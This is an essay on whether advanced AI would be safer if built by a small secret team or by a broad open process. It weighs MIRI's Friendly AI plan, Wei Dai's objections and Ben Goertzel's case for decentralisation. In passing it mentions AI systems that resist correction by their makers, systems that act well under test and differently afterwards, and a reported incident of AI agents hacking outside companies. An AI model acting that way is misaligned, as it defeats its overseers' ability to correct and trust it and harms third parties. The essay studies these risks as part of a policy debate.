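# Would advanced AI be safer if built through a broad collective process than by a small team?

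## What the question asks and how it arose

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Since about 2000, people who think such systems could be dangerous have disagreed about who should build them and how. Some trust a small, careful and closed group, others trust a collective process in which many independent people or bodies build, review or decide, and many trust neither.

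Suppose twenty people build an AI system in private, test it for as long as they like and answer to nobody outside the group. Elsewhere, the same starting design goes through open review, public bodies attach conditions to it, and rival builders make their own versions and look for faults in each other's. The disagreement is over which of the resulting systems deserves more trust.

A broad collective process and a small team would be very unlikely to produce identical systems, because reviewers change designs, deadlines cut testing short, and whoever is in charge chooses what the system should aim at. If the two systems did come out identical, down to every parameter, they would respond in the same way to the same instructions. The process would then matter only for how much outsiders know about the system and who gives it instructions afterwards.

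Much of the dispute concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people mean it to pursue, even when nobody is checking. A system that behaves well during tests but differently afterwards is not aligned. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says it began working on the problem in the early 2000s, more than a decade before the term "alignment" came into use. Until then, its researchers mostly used the term "Friendly AI". They and their critics also wrote about "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence", a mind well beyond any human one.

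### Many builders, many reviewers, many deciders

An AI project can be collective in who builds the system, who reviews it or who makes the decisions, and it can have many participants in one role and few in the others. If five companies each work in secret, there are many builders but no outside reviewers. If one company builds the system and a hundred outsiders examine the design, there are many reviewers, but the company can still ignore their findings. If an international council votes on every step a single laboratory takes, there are many decision-makers but only one builder.

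People use "many deciders" to describe two situations that are close to opposites for safety. In one, a council must agree before anyone switches a system on, so a few doubters can hold it up. In the other, a hundred groups each have the design and may switch it on alone, so one enthusiast is enough to start it.

Advocates of a broad process have wanted different kinds of breadth. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made one of the early cases for openness in 2008. He argued in *Open Source AI* that an open design would discourage corruption among the people in charge, let many minds search for errors, and encourage political cooperation. His case is mostly for having many people review the design and take part in decisions. Seven years later, the founders of OpenAI favored having many builders and owners. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of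 OpenAI*, quotes a biographical account of a dinner at which they asked whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than a large number of independent ones. They chose the large number because they expected the systems to check one another.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other. If published code turned out to contain fewer dangerous mistakes, that would support Hibbard's claim about finding errors, but it would not settle whether ten rival owners of powerful AI would restrain each other or fight.

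### From a closed team to an open-source community

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) described two opposite ways to develop AGI. In the "closed approach", a group chosen for brilliance and moral uprightness works in a top-secret installation. In the "open approach", development happens in public, as it does for the Linux operating system. They asked whether there are meaningful approaches between these two, and there are quite a few.

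A single company can also function as a small team, even if it employs thousands of people and spends billions on computing, because a few people decide what it builds, tests and releases. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of the leading AI companies with an American president who has sole authority over nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, since the harm from releasing a model comes slowly and through other people's misuse, but in both cases one person makes a very large decision.

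Development by several competing companies is another arrangement. There are more builders than with a single small team, and customers can choose between them, but nobody makes decisions for all of them. Each firm controls its own releases and has to guess what the others are doing.

A national project puts one government in charge of a single, probably secret, effort. The government may answer to voters, but they can hardly judge work they cannot see. An international consortium spreads authority over several governments, which might share one laboratory or only inspect each other's. This idea predates the current companies' lead in AI. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* argued that governments might well be the first to build AGI, and that hostility between them would encourage risk-taking.

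The open-source community is at the far end, where anyone may read the design, change it and build from it. Open weights are more limited. A developer publishes a model's trained parameters, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can run and alter the model, but may keep the training data and methods private. Outsiders can then test the finished model thoroughly without having helped make it, but if they find a serious fault, the developer cannot recall the copies.

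### What would count as safer

"Safer" is at least as vague. It could refer to the risk that the system does something none of its makers wanted, or to the risk that it works as intended and someone uses it to seize power. It could also refer to the risk that the system works as intended and nobody seizes power, but its goals turn out to be one group's mistaken values, which by then have had wide effects that are hard to undo.

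Reducing one of these dangers can make another worse. An AI that reliably does what its owner says is much more useful to a would-be dictator than one that might disobey. Progress on alignment therefore makes it more important who owns the AI.

Writers also rank the dangers differently. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, joked that we should weep with joy if a villain were using the first superintelligent AI, because that would mean somebody had it under control. Goertzel, in a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), worried much more about nasty people with early AGI systems than about a sudden runaway. Hibbard gave weight to the risk of a small group using AI to take dictatorial control. People who rank these dangers differently could agree on every fact about how teams and committees behave and still recommend different ways of building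 AI.

The expectations that people commonly start from, before anyone brings evidence, run roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Does the system stay within its makers' intentions? | Is it hard to use for seizing power? | Are its goals free of one group's mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed team | Good, if the team is as careful as it believes | Bad: a few people hold everything | Bad: nobody outside challenges the team's outlook |
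| Competing companies | Doubtful: whoever tests longest ships last | Fairly good, while no company pulls far ahead | Mixed: several outlooks, all of them commercial |
| International consortium | Doubtful: votes do not improve the engineering | Good on paper: governments watch one another | Fairly good: more outlooks get a hearing |
| Open-source community | Good if outsiders find the faults in time, bad if a careless user runs the design first | Good against a monopoly, bad against many small abusers | Fairly good: users can change the goals |

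Nearly every cell depends on a condition that might not hold. A consortium that answers to thirty governments must still entrust its system to particular staff, and a few of them could become able to do what the treaty was meant to prevent. A closed team benefits from being patient only if no competitor is close behind.

There is also no agreed way to weigh the different risks against each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge Western efforts, presents two worlds for comparison. The United States is more likely in the first world than in the second to develop AGI before China, but also more likely to slide into dictatorship. The note offers a tentative view on merging but treats the trade-off between such risks as very hard to settle.

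### How the dispute began and came back

Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By its own account, the institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky concluded that aligning such a system with humane values would be a problem in itself, and most of the institute's research shifted to that problem. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features a benevolent AI would need.

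The institute expected that it, or at least people like its own, would build the AI. In a 2013 discussion, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem and concluded, "so our mission: just go do it". Yudkowsky added that the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but that it needed a project far more concerned with safety than any that then existed. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was one of the sceptical questioners. There was some doubt inside the institute too. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) records a compromise over the bylaws, under which the institute would build such an AI only "as necessary".

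The open-source reply came between 2008 and 2012. Hibbard asked whether the institute meant to create an AI that would take control of the world before governments had time to react. The two camps overlapped at this stage, and in 2008 the institute helped fund the start of OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project. The relationship faded after a change of leadership. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt explained their preference for openness but conceded that they had no rigorous argument for it.

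OpenAI brought the question to people with far more money. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. That December, the founding statement by OpenAI (2015) announced $1 billion in pledges, promised to share any patents with the world and said that researchers would be strongly encouraged to publish. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the statement on OpenAI's website as wanting AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on the site lacks the word "safely".

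Within a week, Alexander objected that publishing everything would let the most careless person in the world set the pace. OpenAI later partly departed from its original form. To raise the billions of dollars it needed for computing and staff, it created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn a limited return.

The dispute returned in 2024, this time with governments as possible builders. A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In its note responding to such proposals, Forethought guessed that merging the Western projects would probably do net harm. By October 2026 the demand for public control had reached opinion journalism. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026)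 objected to leaving such a technology with oligarchs. MIRI now wants everyone to stop developing AI until somebody has solved alignment.

### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

A few American companies build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the moment. This is concentrated development, in which one or a very few organisations make the most capable systems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the models on public sale. OpenAI, Google and Meta also rank ahead of every Chinese developer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

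Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the day a proprietary model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

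Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The estimate from private questions may be more informative, since developers can tune a model, intentionally or not, to questions they have seen. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing systems could be longer than any of these estimates.

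The gap matters to the dispute because it limits how long the leaders could slow down before someone else caught up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei making this point about China. Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough.

No broad collective process builds AI at the frontier. Even open-weight models come from companies that train them privately and then publish them, so the public can run and alter them only after the companies have made the main choices. Outsiders have gained a larger role in reviewing AI than in building it. After an incident in July 2026, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies, over 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter asking the industry to slow its pace. According to Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), the leading developers then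 agreed at the White House to let third-party evaluators work inside their laboratories. As the column describes it, the agreement leaves development to the companies.

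## The case for a small, careful team

People who want a small team to build advanced AI think the consequences of a mistake would be so severe that ordinary care is not enough, and that very few people will ever take more than ordinary care. They do not usually think that small groups are wise in general. Yudkowsky and MIRI developed the argument in the most detail, starting in about 2001, and MIRI has since abandoned the plan based on it.

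### Why good intentions would not be enough

Engineers normally learn from failures. When a bridge collapses, they find out why and build the next one better. Yudkowsky does not expect this to work for an AI much more capable than its makers. If such a system has the wrong goals, it may be able to prevent anyone from correcting them, so its makers might not get the chance to learn from the first serious failure. They would have to get the important parts right before seeing the system do anything dangerous.

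Meaning well does not help much with this, as the institute's own beginnings show. Its founders hurried towards smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky looked back on those years and asked why it is so hard for an AI researcher to say "Stop". Part of the answer was status, because a researcher who admits to not being ready to write code looks like a failure. Anyone who has raised venture capital on a promise of returns in five years has even more reason to keep going.

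Most AI researchers presumably want their work to turn out well. Yudkowsky thought it much rarer for someone to intend to build AGI, admit they don't yet know how, and work on the missing knowledge instead of writing code.

In the 2013 discussion that Open Philanthropy recorded, Yudkowsky said concern for safety had to shape a project from the ground up, because he knew of no technique for turning a powerful system made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI. He therefore rejected the idea that a small group might do more good by advising larger projects. The institute was gathering people to do the research themselves, more than to influence others.

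Much of the argument depends on this step, because if developers can make a system safe after they have built it, careful people could help as reviewers or late hires and would have little reason to build their own. Today's laboratories train a general model first and shape its behaviour afterwards, which is roughly what Yudkowsky doubted would work. Nobody knows yet how well this will work for systems far beyond human ability.

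The institute also expected little from governments. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, quotes the institute's prediction that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It counted instead on the most advanced projects to handle safety themselves. Hibbard called this neglect of politics a fundamental error.

That left the institute to do the job. In a video first posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky explained why it was founded: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A commenter transcribed the video in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), an essay by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had argued against the plan since 2004.

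*Building toward a Friendly AI team* lists fairly mundane preparations: an endowment to pay core researchers, a more profitable annual conference so that not all income came from donations, and advice from university department heads on running a team for advanced technical research. Yudkowsky looked for recruits among winners of mathematics and programming olympiads, and wanted as much variety of genius as would fit into a very small group. So he wanted the team to be small partly because he expected few people to qualify.

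### A team that can stop

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, gave a different reason for keeping the team small. In a comment that Wei Dai quoted in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Shulman said that a main purpose of such a team is to be able to "actually stop and abandon a line of research" that it cannot show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire", after a programmers' joke about an instruction that destroys the computer. Shulman expected a good team to demand very high standards of proof and to allow for its own limits and biases.

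On this view, a small team is valuable because it might refuse to build a system that could be unsafe. Suppose a researcher finds a possible flaw in the fourth year of a project, and nobody can rule it out. In a small team with patient funders, perhaps four people have to be persuaded. All four can follow the argument, and together they can end the project that day.

In a market, nobody can drop a design on everyone's behalf. If one company drops it, its customers and some of its engineers may move to a company that kept it. The company would also need the agreement of investors who put in money expecting a product.

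In a bureaucracy, the person with the authority to stop the programme is seldom the one who understands the flaw. A report of the flaw has to pass through several offices whose budgets depend on the programme, and each official can reasonably leave the decision to the next. Bureaucracies are often good at delaying a launch, but much worse at abandoning years of their own work because of an argument that only a few specialists can follow.

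But Shulman's claim assumed a team that had already been optimised in every other way. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, Dai doubted that one could count on such a team. Defenders of the plan said it was too early to reject it, and that a serious investigation should come before any decision to build or give up. But the investigators would have joined to build a Friendly AI. They might be overconfident, reluctant to waste the work already done, or attached to the idea of being the builders, and a small team has few members without that attachment.

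Stopping also does little good if others are close behind with the same design.

### What an adequate project would need

In 2017 Yudkowsky drafted a checklist for projects that intend to build AGI, which MIRI published in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Five of its six conditions are harder to meet in a big project. None of them limits staff numbers, though, and MIRI wrote in 2017 that AGI might come from anything between a small startup and a large multinational collaboration.

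One of Yudkowsky's conditions, trustworthy command, requires that the people who control the project be fit to control a running AGI and have control both legally and in practice. Different people can hold legal and practical control. For example, a board may own the code while a few engineers hold the passwords. Each additional shareholder, parent company or ministry is another party that could overrule the trusted people at a critical moment.

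Research closure means that the project can keep its results within a trusted part of the organisation and does so by default. Academic researchers publish by default, since they build careers that way. A large project will probably employ many people with that habit, and it has to share results among more of them to get its work done. This is the condition most directly opposed to Hibbard's open design.

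Strong operational security means protecting the code, and any ideas that would let someone rebuild it quickly, from thieves as capable as a national intelligence agency. One careless or bribed employee may be enough to lose the code. Even without theft, researchers can quit and start a competing company with what they have learned, as one reader of the checklist pointed out. Anthropic, for example, was founded by people who had worked at OpenAI.

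The project's leaders and staff also need a credible commitment to the common good, which for Yudkowsky covers the people alive now and humanity's long-term future. Ten colleagues may know each other well enough to judge whether they share that commitment. A company hiring thousands has to choose people mostly by skill, and some of its hires will have come for the pay.

The condition called alignment mindset requires at least one person who understands AI and security well enough to invent new safety measures, and who directs the technical work or can overrule whoever does. Everyone else has to expect the task to be extremely difficult and dangerous. Security specialists similarly look for the unchecked assumption that could make a system fail, instead of confirming that it usually works. If few people think this way, each round of hiring lowers the share of the team that does.

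The remaining condition, sufficient resources, favours a larger project. A careful project needs enough computing power, talent and private insight to stay far enough ahead of less careful ones that it can spend substantial time on safety.

Whether a small team can satisfy all six conditions depends heavily on whether money or ideas limit progress. One defender of MIRI's plan in the 2025 discussion still thinks that superintelligence "doesn't require much compute, just ideas", in which case a few brilliant people could get there first. Current methods cost billions of dollars in computing. A project with that much money is likely to be a large company or a state, and will struggle with the other five conditions. Even if a few people make all its decisions, they cannot personally vouch for several thousand employees.

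In 2017, MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions. When the checklist came out on a forum five years later, one of the forum's moderators had the same impression of the AI companies.

### Could the team know that it was right?

Shulman's team stops when it cannot show that a design is safe. Dai objected in 2013 that it could never show this, at least for the kind of AI the institute had in mind. An AI that shapes the whole future has built-in answers to philosophical questions, such as which beings count as persons or how to decide under uncertainty. Once the AI is in charge, those answers may be permanent. Philosophers have almost never settled a major question to each other's satisfaction. A team that judges its chances by the record of similar attempts (the "outside view") should therefore expect some of its answers to be wrong.

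One commenter replied that this record is misleading, since people stop calling a problem philosophy once they have solved it. Dai answered that the problems that moved into the sciences generally had a straightforward test, such as a proof or an experiment, and that the problems in designing a Friendly AI did not seem to have one. Someone in the same discussion quoted the philosopher David Chalmers on a 2009 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers, in which those who took a side on important questions typically split roughly 50–50, 60–40 or 70–30.

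Yudkowsky answered that he did not see why other people's failures should count against him. He expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once the confusion was gone. The philosophers who could not agree about free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures" who thought in ways he would never try. He would have been more nervous if someone using his methods had spent decades failing at one of these problems.

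Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be hard to find. The answer to whether P equals NP, a famous question about what computers can solve efficiently, is a single bit. His main fear was that Yudkowsky would solve the problems "incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that he would fail and waste his donors' money.

Dai's argument is stronger. Anyone with a new approach can feel that earlier failures don't apply to it, so that feeling is poor evidence. Yudkowsky's case would have been stronger if informed outsiders had examined his solutions and been convinced. Dai had examined several, including those on ethics and personal identity, and had written posts about the flaws he found.

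A separate criticism is that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects dramatic predictions he made about technology and its risks at each stage of his career, and argues that he has not obviously learned from the ones that look wrong. Its author later wrote that a second version should either drop the overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. In Yudkowsky's defense, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, pointed to an early paper in which Yudkowsky disclaimed strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence, and said he might switch jobs if it was not. A careful team would want members who admit this kind of uncertainty, though it is easier for people to be modest about a choice of strategy than about a proof they have just finished.

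Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Dai counted as affiliated with MIRI, thought both men were too sure about the philosophy. He suggested that developers could aim for a system that leaves its owners in control and able to go on thinking, so that nobody has to settle the deep questions first. There are usually many ways to reach a goal, he reasoned, and it would take a strong reason to expect all of them to need the same impossible step. Dai doubted that people who took the time to stay in control could keep up with those who did not.

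If Christiano is right, the outside view is a weaker objection to the team's design, because the design settles fewer questions permanently. But the owners keep a great deal of power.

Dai also complained that MIRI's staff often left his criticism unanswered. A commenter who offered to reply for MIRI said that explaining strategy takes enormous amounts of time, giving the example of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which was going to take about two and a half years and covered perhaps a tenth of the basics. Dai called this a generic excuse, because he already shared most of MIRI's assumptions and was disputing only one or two points at a time. Replying was probably a real burden for a small organisation, but a group that doesn't have time to answer its best-informed critics is also likely to miss some of its own mistakes.

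### Hidden problems, power and consent

By 2025 MIRI had dropped its plan because alignment looked too hard. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argued that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy. His objections included the team's reliance on ethical theory of its own making and what he calls illegible safety problems, which are real dangers that are hard to notice or hard to explain to the people making the decisions.

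He argued that a small team had little chance of finding all such problems in time. Even if the design had been perfectly safe, the team could not have been justified in feeling sure of that. A rational team would therefore never have launched the system, so the plan was pointless unless the team was willing to launch anyway, which would have been reckless.

A commenter who had signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence took a middle position, arguing that a team can try to solve the problem without being overconfident and build only if the solution holds up. The commenter would want the team to go ahead if there were a real solution, repeated checks of everything, and a "sane and moral process" for governing the result.

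Dai doubted that a team working fast and in secret, with no outsiders to check its work, would find its own errors, since even published security proofs, open to every expert in the field, have later turned out to rest on false assumptions. Yudkowsky had once said that he would not flinch from trying to solve all the philosophical problems himself, and Dai had asked him how the others would catch his mistakes if he was the team's only philosopher. Dai would be more comfortable with scrutiny by thousands of leading researchers over years or decades. The signatory replied that experts can sometimes know that a system is secure in certain senses, no matter how many other people have been wrong about theirs.

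The two were partly talking about different thresholds. Dai wanted the confidence a team would need if it could wait instead. The signatory was thinking of desperate circumstances, in which somebody else is about to build something worse and a design that is probably safe might be better than one that probably isn't. But Dai rejected even the rule that nobody should build AGI unless someone else is going to build it anyway. People tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless, so each team would conclude that the exception applied to it.

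Success would have created its own problem, because a small group would at some point have held "world-altering (or world-destroying) power." MIRI's later plans may have made this problem worse. MIRI first had in mind a "sovereign" AI, which would pursue humanity's good without taking further orders. In the mid-2010s it switched to a "task" AI, which would carry out limited jobs for its operators. MIRI's writers expected the task AI to be easier to make safe. But they also acknowledged, in a passage that the commenter jessicata quoted, that a sovereign's makers would face temptation mainly during development, whereas a task AI's users would face it for as long as they used the AI.

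Dai also objected that the project would lack consent. He argued that most of the world would not have trusted MIRI with it if they had known, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules to carry it out. The Statement on Superintelligence opposes building any superintelligence without strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe, and Dai could not see how a fast and secret project might meet that standard. The signatory agreed that consent and the concentration of power were very serious concerns, but thought that in practice they would not necessarily be reasons to hold back. This disagreement is more about ethics than about teams, because if it is wrong to impose a risk on people without asking them, even when doing so lowers the total danger, the plan would still be wrong however rigorous the team was.

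Dai's last charge was that the plan predictably drew others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, into a race and made it harder for advocates of a pause to get attention. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first came across the idea of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. A commenter objected that these events came from Yudkowsky's publicity and networking, which MIRI could have done without planning to build anything. DeepMind took a very different technical approach and probably expected MIRI to fail. The objection seems right about the plan itself. Talking about powerful AI may well have sped up its development, but there is little evidence that a plan to build it in secret did.

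Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment, replied more generally that he had always understood the plan as very bad but better than every other plan. A list of its faults cannot refute that, he argued, without a comparison to the alternatives. A commenter in the same discussion expected a large public project to have most of the same faults.

Dai's alternative was to delay AI and meanwhile use methods such as embryo selection to raise more people of exceptional intelligence, who could work on the problem as adults. The commenter who had defended MIRI over DeepMind objected that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI.

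Dai thinks that neither a small team nor a large community should be building advanced AI yet. When someone suggested in 2013 that MIRI might hand the problem to a wide academic community, he called that "almost certainly not safe", because impatient people would use the results before the safety work was done.

### From building to opposing

People disagree about how firmly MIRI ever held the plan. Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, remembered a different strategy of making technical progress, creating a field that could help, and improving the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. He objected strongly when Dai described the plan as building an AI "to take over the world", and Dai changed the wording to "world-altering". The 2011 video leaves little doubt that the institute once meant to build a Friendly AI, but it is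 less clear how long that intention lasted.

By 2017 the official strategy was for a project that met the conditions on the checklist to build an AI with the minimum abilities needed to end the period of acute danger. Yudkowsky called such a step a "pivotal act". Examples included running human minds on computers at high speed and preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. Humanity could then decide on its long-term future without a deadline. Staff also discussed destroying the world's advanced computer chips, but Dai remarked that everyone would start making new ones the next day.

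In 2018 MIRI began to keep most of its new research private, and in 2020 it announced that the main line of that research had largely failed. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI had once expected nothing workable from Congress, but its new strategy depended on governments. One reader asked how confident MIRI was that a foundational research group could make a difference in policy. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly supports preparing an off switch for AI development but somewhat disagrees with a long halt.

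A MIRI staff member explained in 2022 that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, thought their research was producing results too slowly given how soon they expected AGI. MIRI's stated reason for the change was therefore slow progress, not distrust of small teams. If that was the real reason, MIRI conceded that alignment is hard and time is short, but neither accepted nor answered Dai's other objections. Someone who still liked the original argument could say that a small team remains the right builder, but that no team has the knowledge yet.

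Habryka saw the change as a success for Shulman's prediction. MIRI had done confidential research, possibly hoping to build an aligned AI, and stopped when it realised that this would not work. Few organisations publicly give up their central project, and MIRI did so without a regulator forcing it to.

But MIRI stopped when it had nothing to launch. Shulman's argument depends on a team being willing to stop after years of work, with a design that seems finished, because of a remaining doubt. MIRI never came near that situation. Dai thinks this was lucky, and that if MIRI's ideas had almost worked, it would have had a high chance of destroying the world. MIRI was also a nonprofit with no product to sell. A company with investors and customers would find it much harder to give up, so MIRI's example offers little reassurance about the small groups who now run the leading AI companies.

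The halt that MIRI now demands would apply to careful teams as well as careless ones, and MIRI's strategy leaves open who should build advanced AI after the halt ends.

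## The case for a broad and open process

People who want to build advanced AI in the open mostly doubt that anyone could stop its development. Goertzel and Pitt gave several reasons for this doubt in 2012. A government that banned AGI research would have to tell it apart from ordinary software, and a dozen specialists had recently held a workshop largely to devise tests for this without reaching a definite conclusion. Countries that ignored a ban would gain an economic advantage over those that obeyed it. Other governments would also find a forbidden AI project harder to detect than a nuclear test. A ban that many countries broke might be worse than none, because the first AGI would be more likely to come from people with little interest in ethics.

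Goertzel and Pitt therefore assumed that somebody would build AGI and asked how to do it well. They preferred public development, which is one of several proposals on this side of the dispute. Some people want many companies to compete under ordinary law, and others want everyone to be able to use AI and nobody to be in charge of it.

### Distrust of elites

Goertzel and Pitt started from strong scepticism about "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone. Their scepticism extended even to a group of real saints, so they were not accusing anyone of bad motives.

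They also wanted to take good ideas from anyone in the world, not just the people a closed team could hire. They valued public criticism because an outside theorist has to read a design to find a specific flaw in it, and they had found that private code rarely gets as much criticism as public code. How much this criticism matters for safety depends on whether the extra critics catch the dangerous errors.

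Their last argument was that secrecy does not reliably keep AI away from bad people. Someone may subvert the group's leaders, an outside party may take the work by force, or a member may defect for money, for power or because of a quarrel. They wrote that history is full of such cases, though they didn't name any.

All of these failures put the design in the hands of people the group did not choose, but an open project does that from the start. Because of these failures, secrecy protects less than its defenders hope, but it does not follow that publishing protects more. A secret that leaks after five years has still delayed access to the design by five years. The advantage of openness would have to be that everyone else has the design too, and can use those years to find its faults and prepare defences.

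Goertzel and Pitt admitted that their case was not rigorous, but doubted that anyone could do better. There are qualitative reasons on both sides, and weighing them requires too many assumptions. As developers of OpenCog, they also had a stake in the answer.

In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel (2016) argued that even if the right small group could build a better system than a large, mixed crowd, open development would not stop it, because a smart and altruistic group could copy the public code and perfect its own version. He also compared AGI to the core of an operating system, a technically difficult kind of software that open-source communities have built well, though companies have done better at user interfaces. An open community also has no product to sell, so its members are less likely to overlook risks outside a business plan.

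The point about copying is good but limited. A careful group can spend as long as it likes improving its own copy, but it can't make anyone else wait.

### Goertzel's seven hinges

In June 2026 Goertzel published a much more detailed argument, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, in reply to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic wanted the world to keep the option of slowing down, and OpenAI wanted the United States to stay ahead while it built up defences. Goertzel says each company mistook one factor for the whole answer. He argues that whether openness or secrecy is safer depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges. His goal is narrower than full alignment. He wants AI that never destroys or gravely harms humanity, even if its other values are strange to us.

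Goertzel builds and promotes Hyperon, the system he thinks meets these conditions best. It combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning and a search that evolves small programs. He plans to run it on ASI Chain, a blockchain network of many machines with no central owner. In an interview with Liron Shapira, published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he explained that customers' subscriptions would create demand for a related digital token, which had a market value of $541 million at the time. He would also speed up everyone's AI research if he could, because he expects his own group to build AGI first.

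He may still be right, but this is a good reason to separate his arguments for decentralisation from his arguments for Hyperon. His points about defence and stewardship mostly apply to any decentralised project, while those about observability, takeoff and forkability depend on Hyperon. His points about the other two hinges depend partly on it.

Governments could find and limit the first AGI if it needed a giant supercomputer, but not if it could run on scattered everyday machines, so keeping it closed is a realistic option only in the first case. This reasoning applies to any system, but Goertzel expects AGI to run on scattered machines mainly because he designed Hyperon to use them. Frontier models still cost billions of dollars in computing. If Hyperon is what would end governments' ability to limit AGI, someone who wants the world to be able to pause could reasonably see that as a reason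 not to finish it.

People need to see what a near-AGI is doing, whether it has rewritten its own code, and whether someone has copied it. Hyperon keeps much of its knowledge and reasoning in explicit form, so a person can read the steps that led to a conclusion. A large neural network is much harder to read, even when its parameters are published. This is an argument for one kind of design, which a closed company could also adopt, and openness would only let more people read those steps.

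Once AI starts improving itself, its progress may speed up gradually or leap ahead, and being first matters far more if it leaps. Goertzel doesn't claim to know which will happen, but he argues that people could follow Hyperon's progress because it changes in small, legible steps. That seems plausible at moderate speeds. But if a system made a million changes overnight, people couldn't keep up, even if each change were readable.

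Goertzel calls forkability the crux, meaning how easily someone can make a separate copy of a system and run it for their own purposes. He grants that ordinary open weights are trivially easy to fork, and that whoever downloads them can train the safety measures away. He expects Hyperon to be different because much of its ability would come from the live network, with its shared, constantly updated model of the world and its many cooperating agents. A thief could copy the code but would not have the network.

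Goertzel admits that a determined state might rebuild enough of the network to matter. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he proposes a cryptographic technique to make that harder, an idea he says came together half a day after he finished the first essay. Decentralised AI in general can be forked, which counts against openness, and his defence depends on a network he was still preparing to launch.

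Goertzel thinks the shared network would keep pulling ahead of a breakaway copy, because more participants would make it improve faster. Something similar may happen in any large open project that people keep contributing to. It has not happened at the AI frontier, where companies train even the open-weight models in private.

An early advantage in AI may help either attackers or defenders more. Goertzel compares an open network to an immune system, in which thousands of people look for threats and quickly share repairs. The comparison applies to any transparent project and is most convincing for software, which people can patch. He concedes that it is weak for engineered diseases, because even a fast response can't take back a pathogen.

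**Stewardship.** Whoever is in charge should want what is good for people and be competent enough to act on it. He argues that a company answers to shareholders and a state seeks its own dominance, while a decentralised network would pursue some blend of what its participants want. This is his most general argument, and it concerns motives more than competence, though he says a well-meaning steward who can't keep up fails as badly as a selfish one. He acknowledges that large token holders could capture a network that allocates votes by tokens. ASI Chain would have reputation-weighted votes and constitutional limits to prevent this, but he calls a robust version of such governance a design goal, not a guarantee.

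Goertzel denies that decentralisation is automatically safe. He rejects a closed corporate laboratory and "an uncoordinated swarm of black-box open weights" equally. The open community in December 2026 has something fairly close to that swarm, so his essay gives little support to the open-weight models that people can download.

He told Shapira that he worries most about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will try to use AGI for their own ends. He said the choice then seems to be between many groups in every country doing their own thing with AGI, and Trump, Xi and Putin each controlling an AGI. He considered a benevolent and democratic world government a pleasant idea for science fiction. His comparison leaves out options in between, such as inspections or a treaty among a few governments, and this omission makes openness look better.

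### Many products under one law

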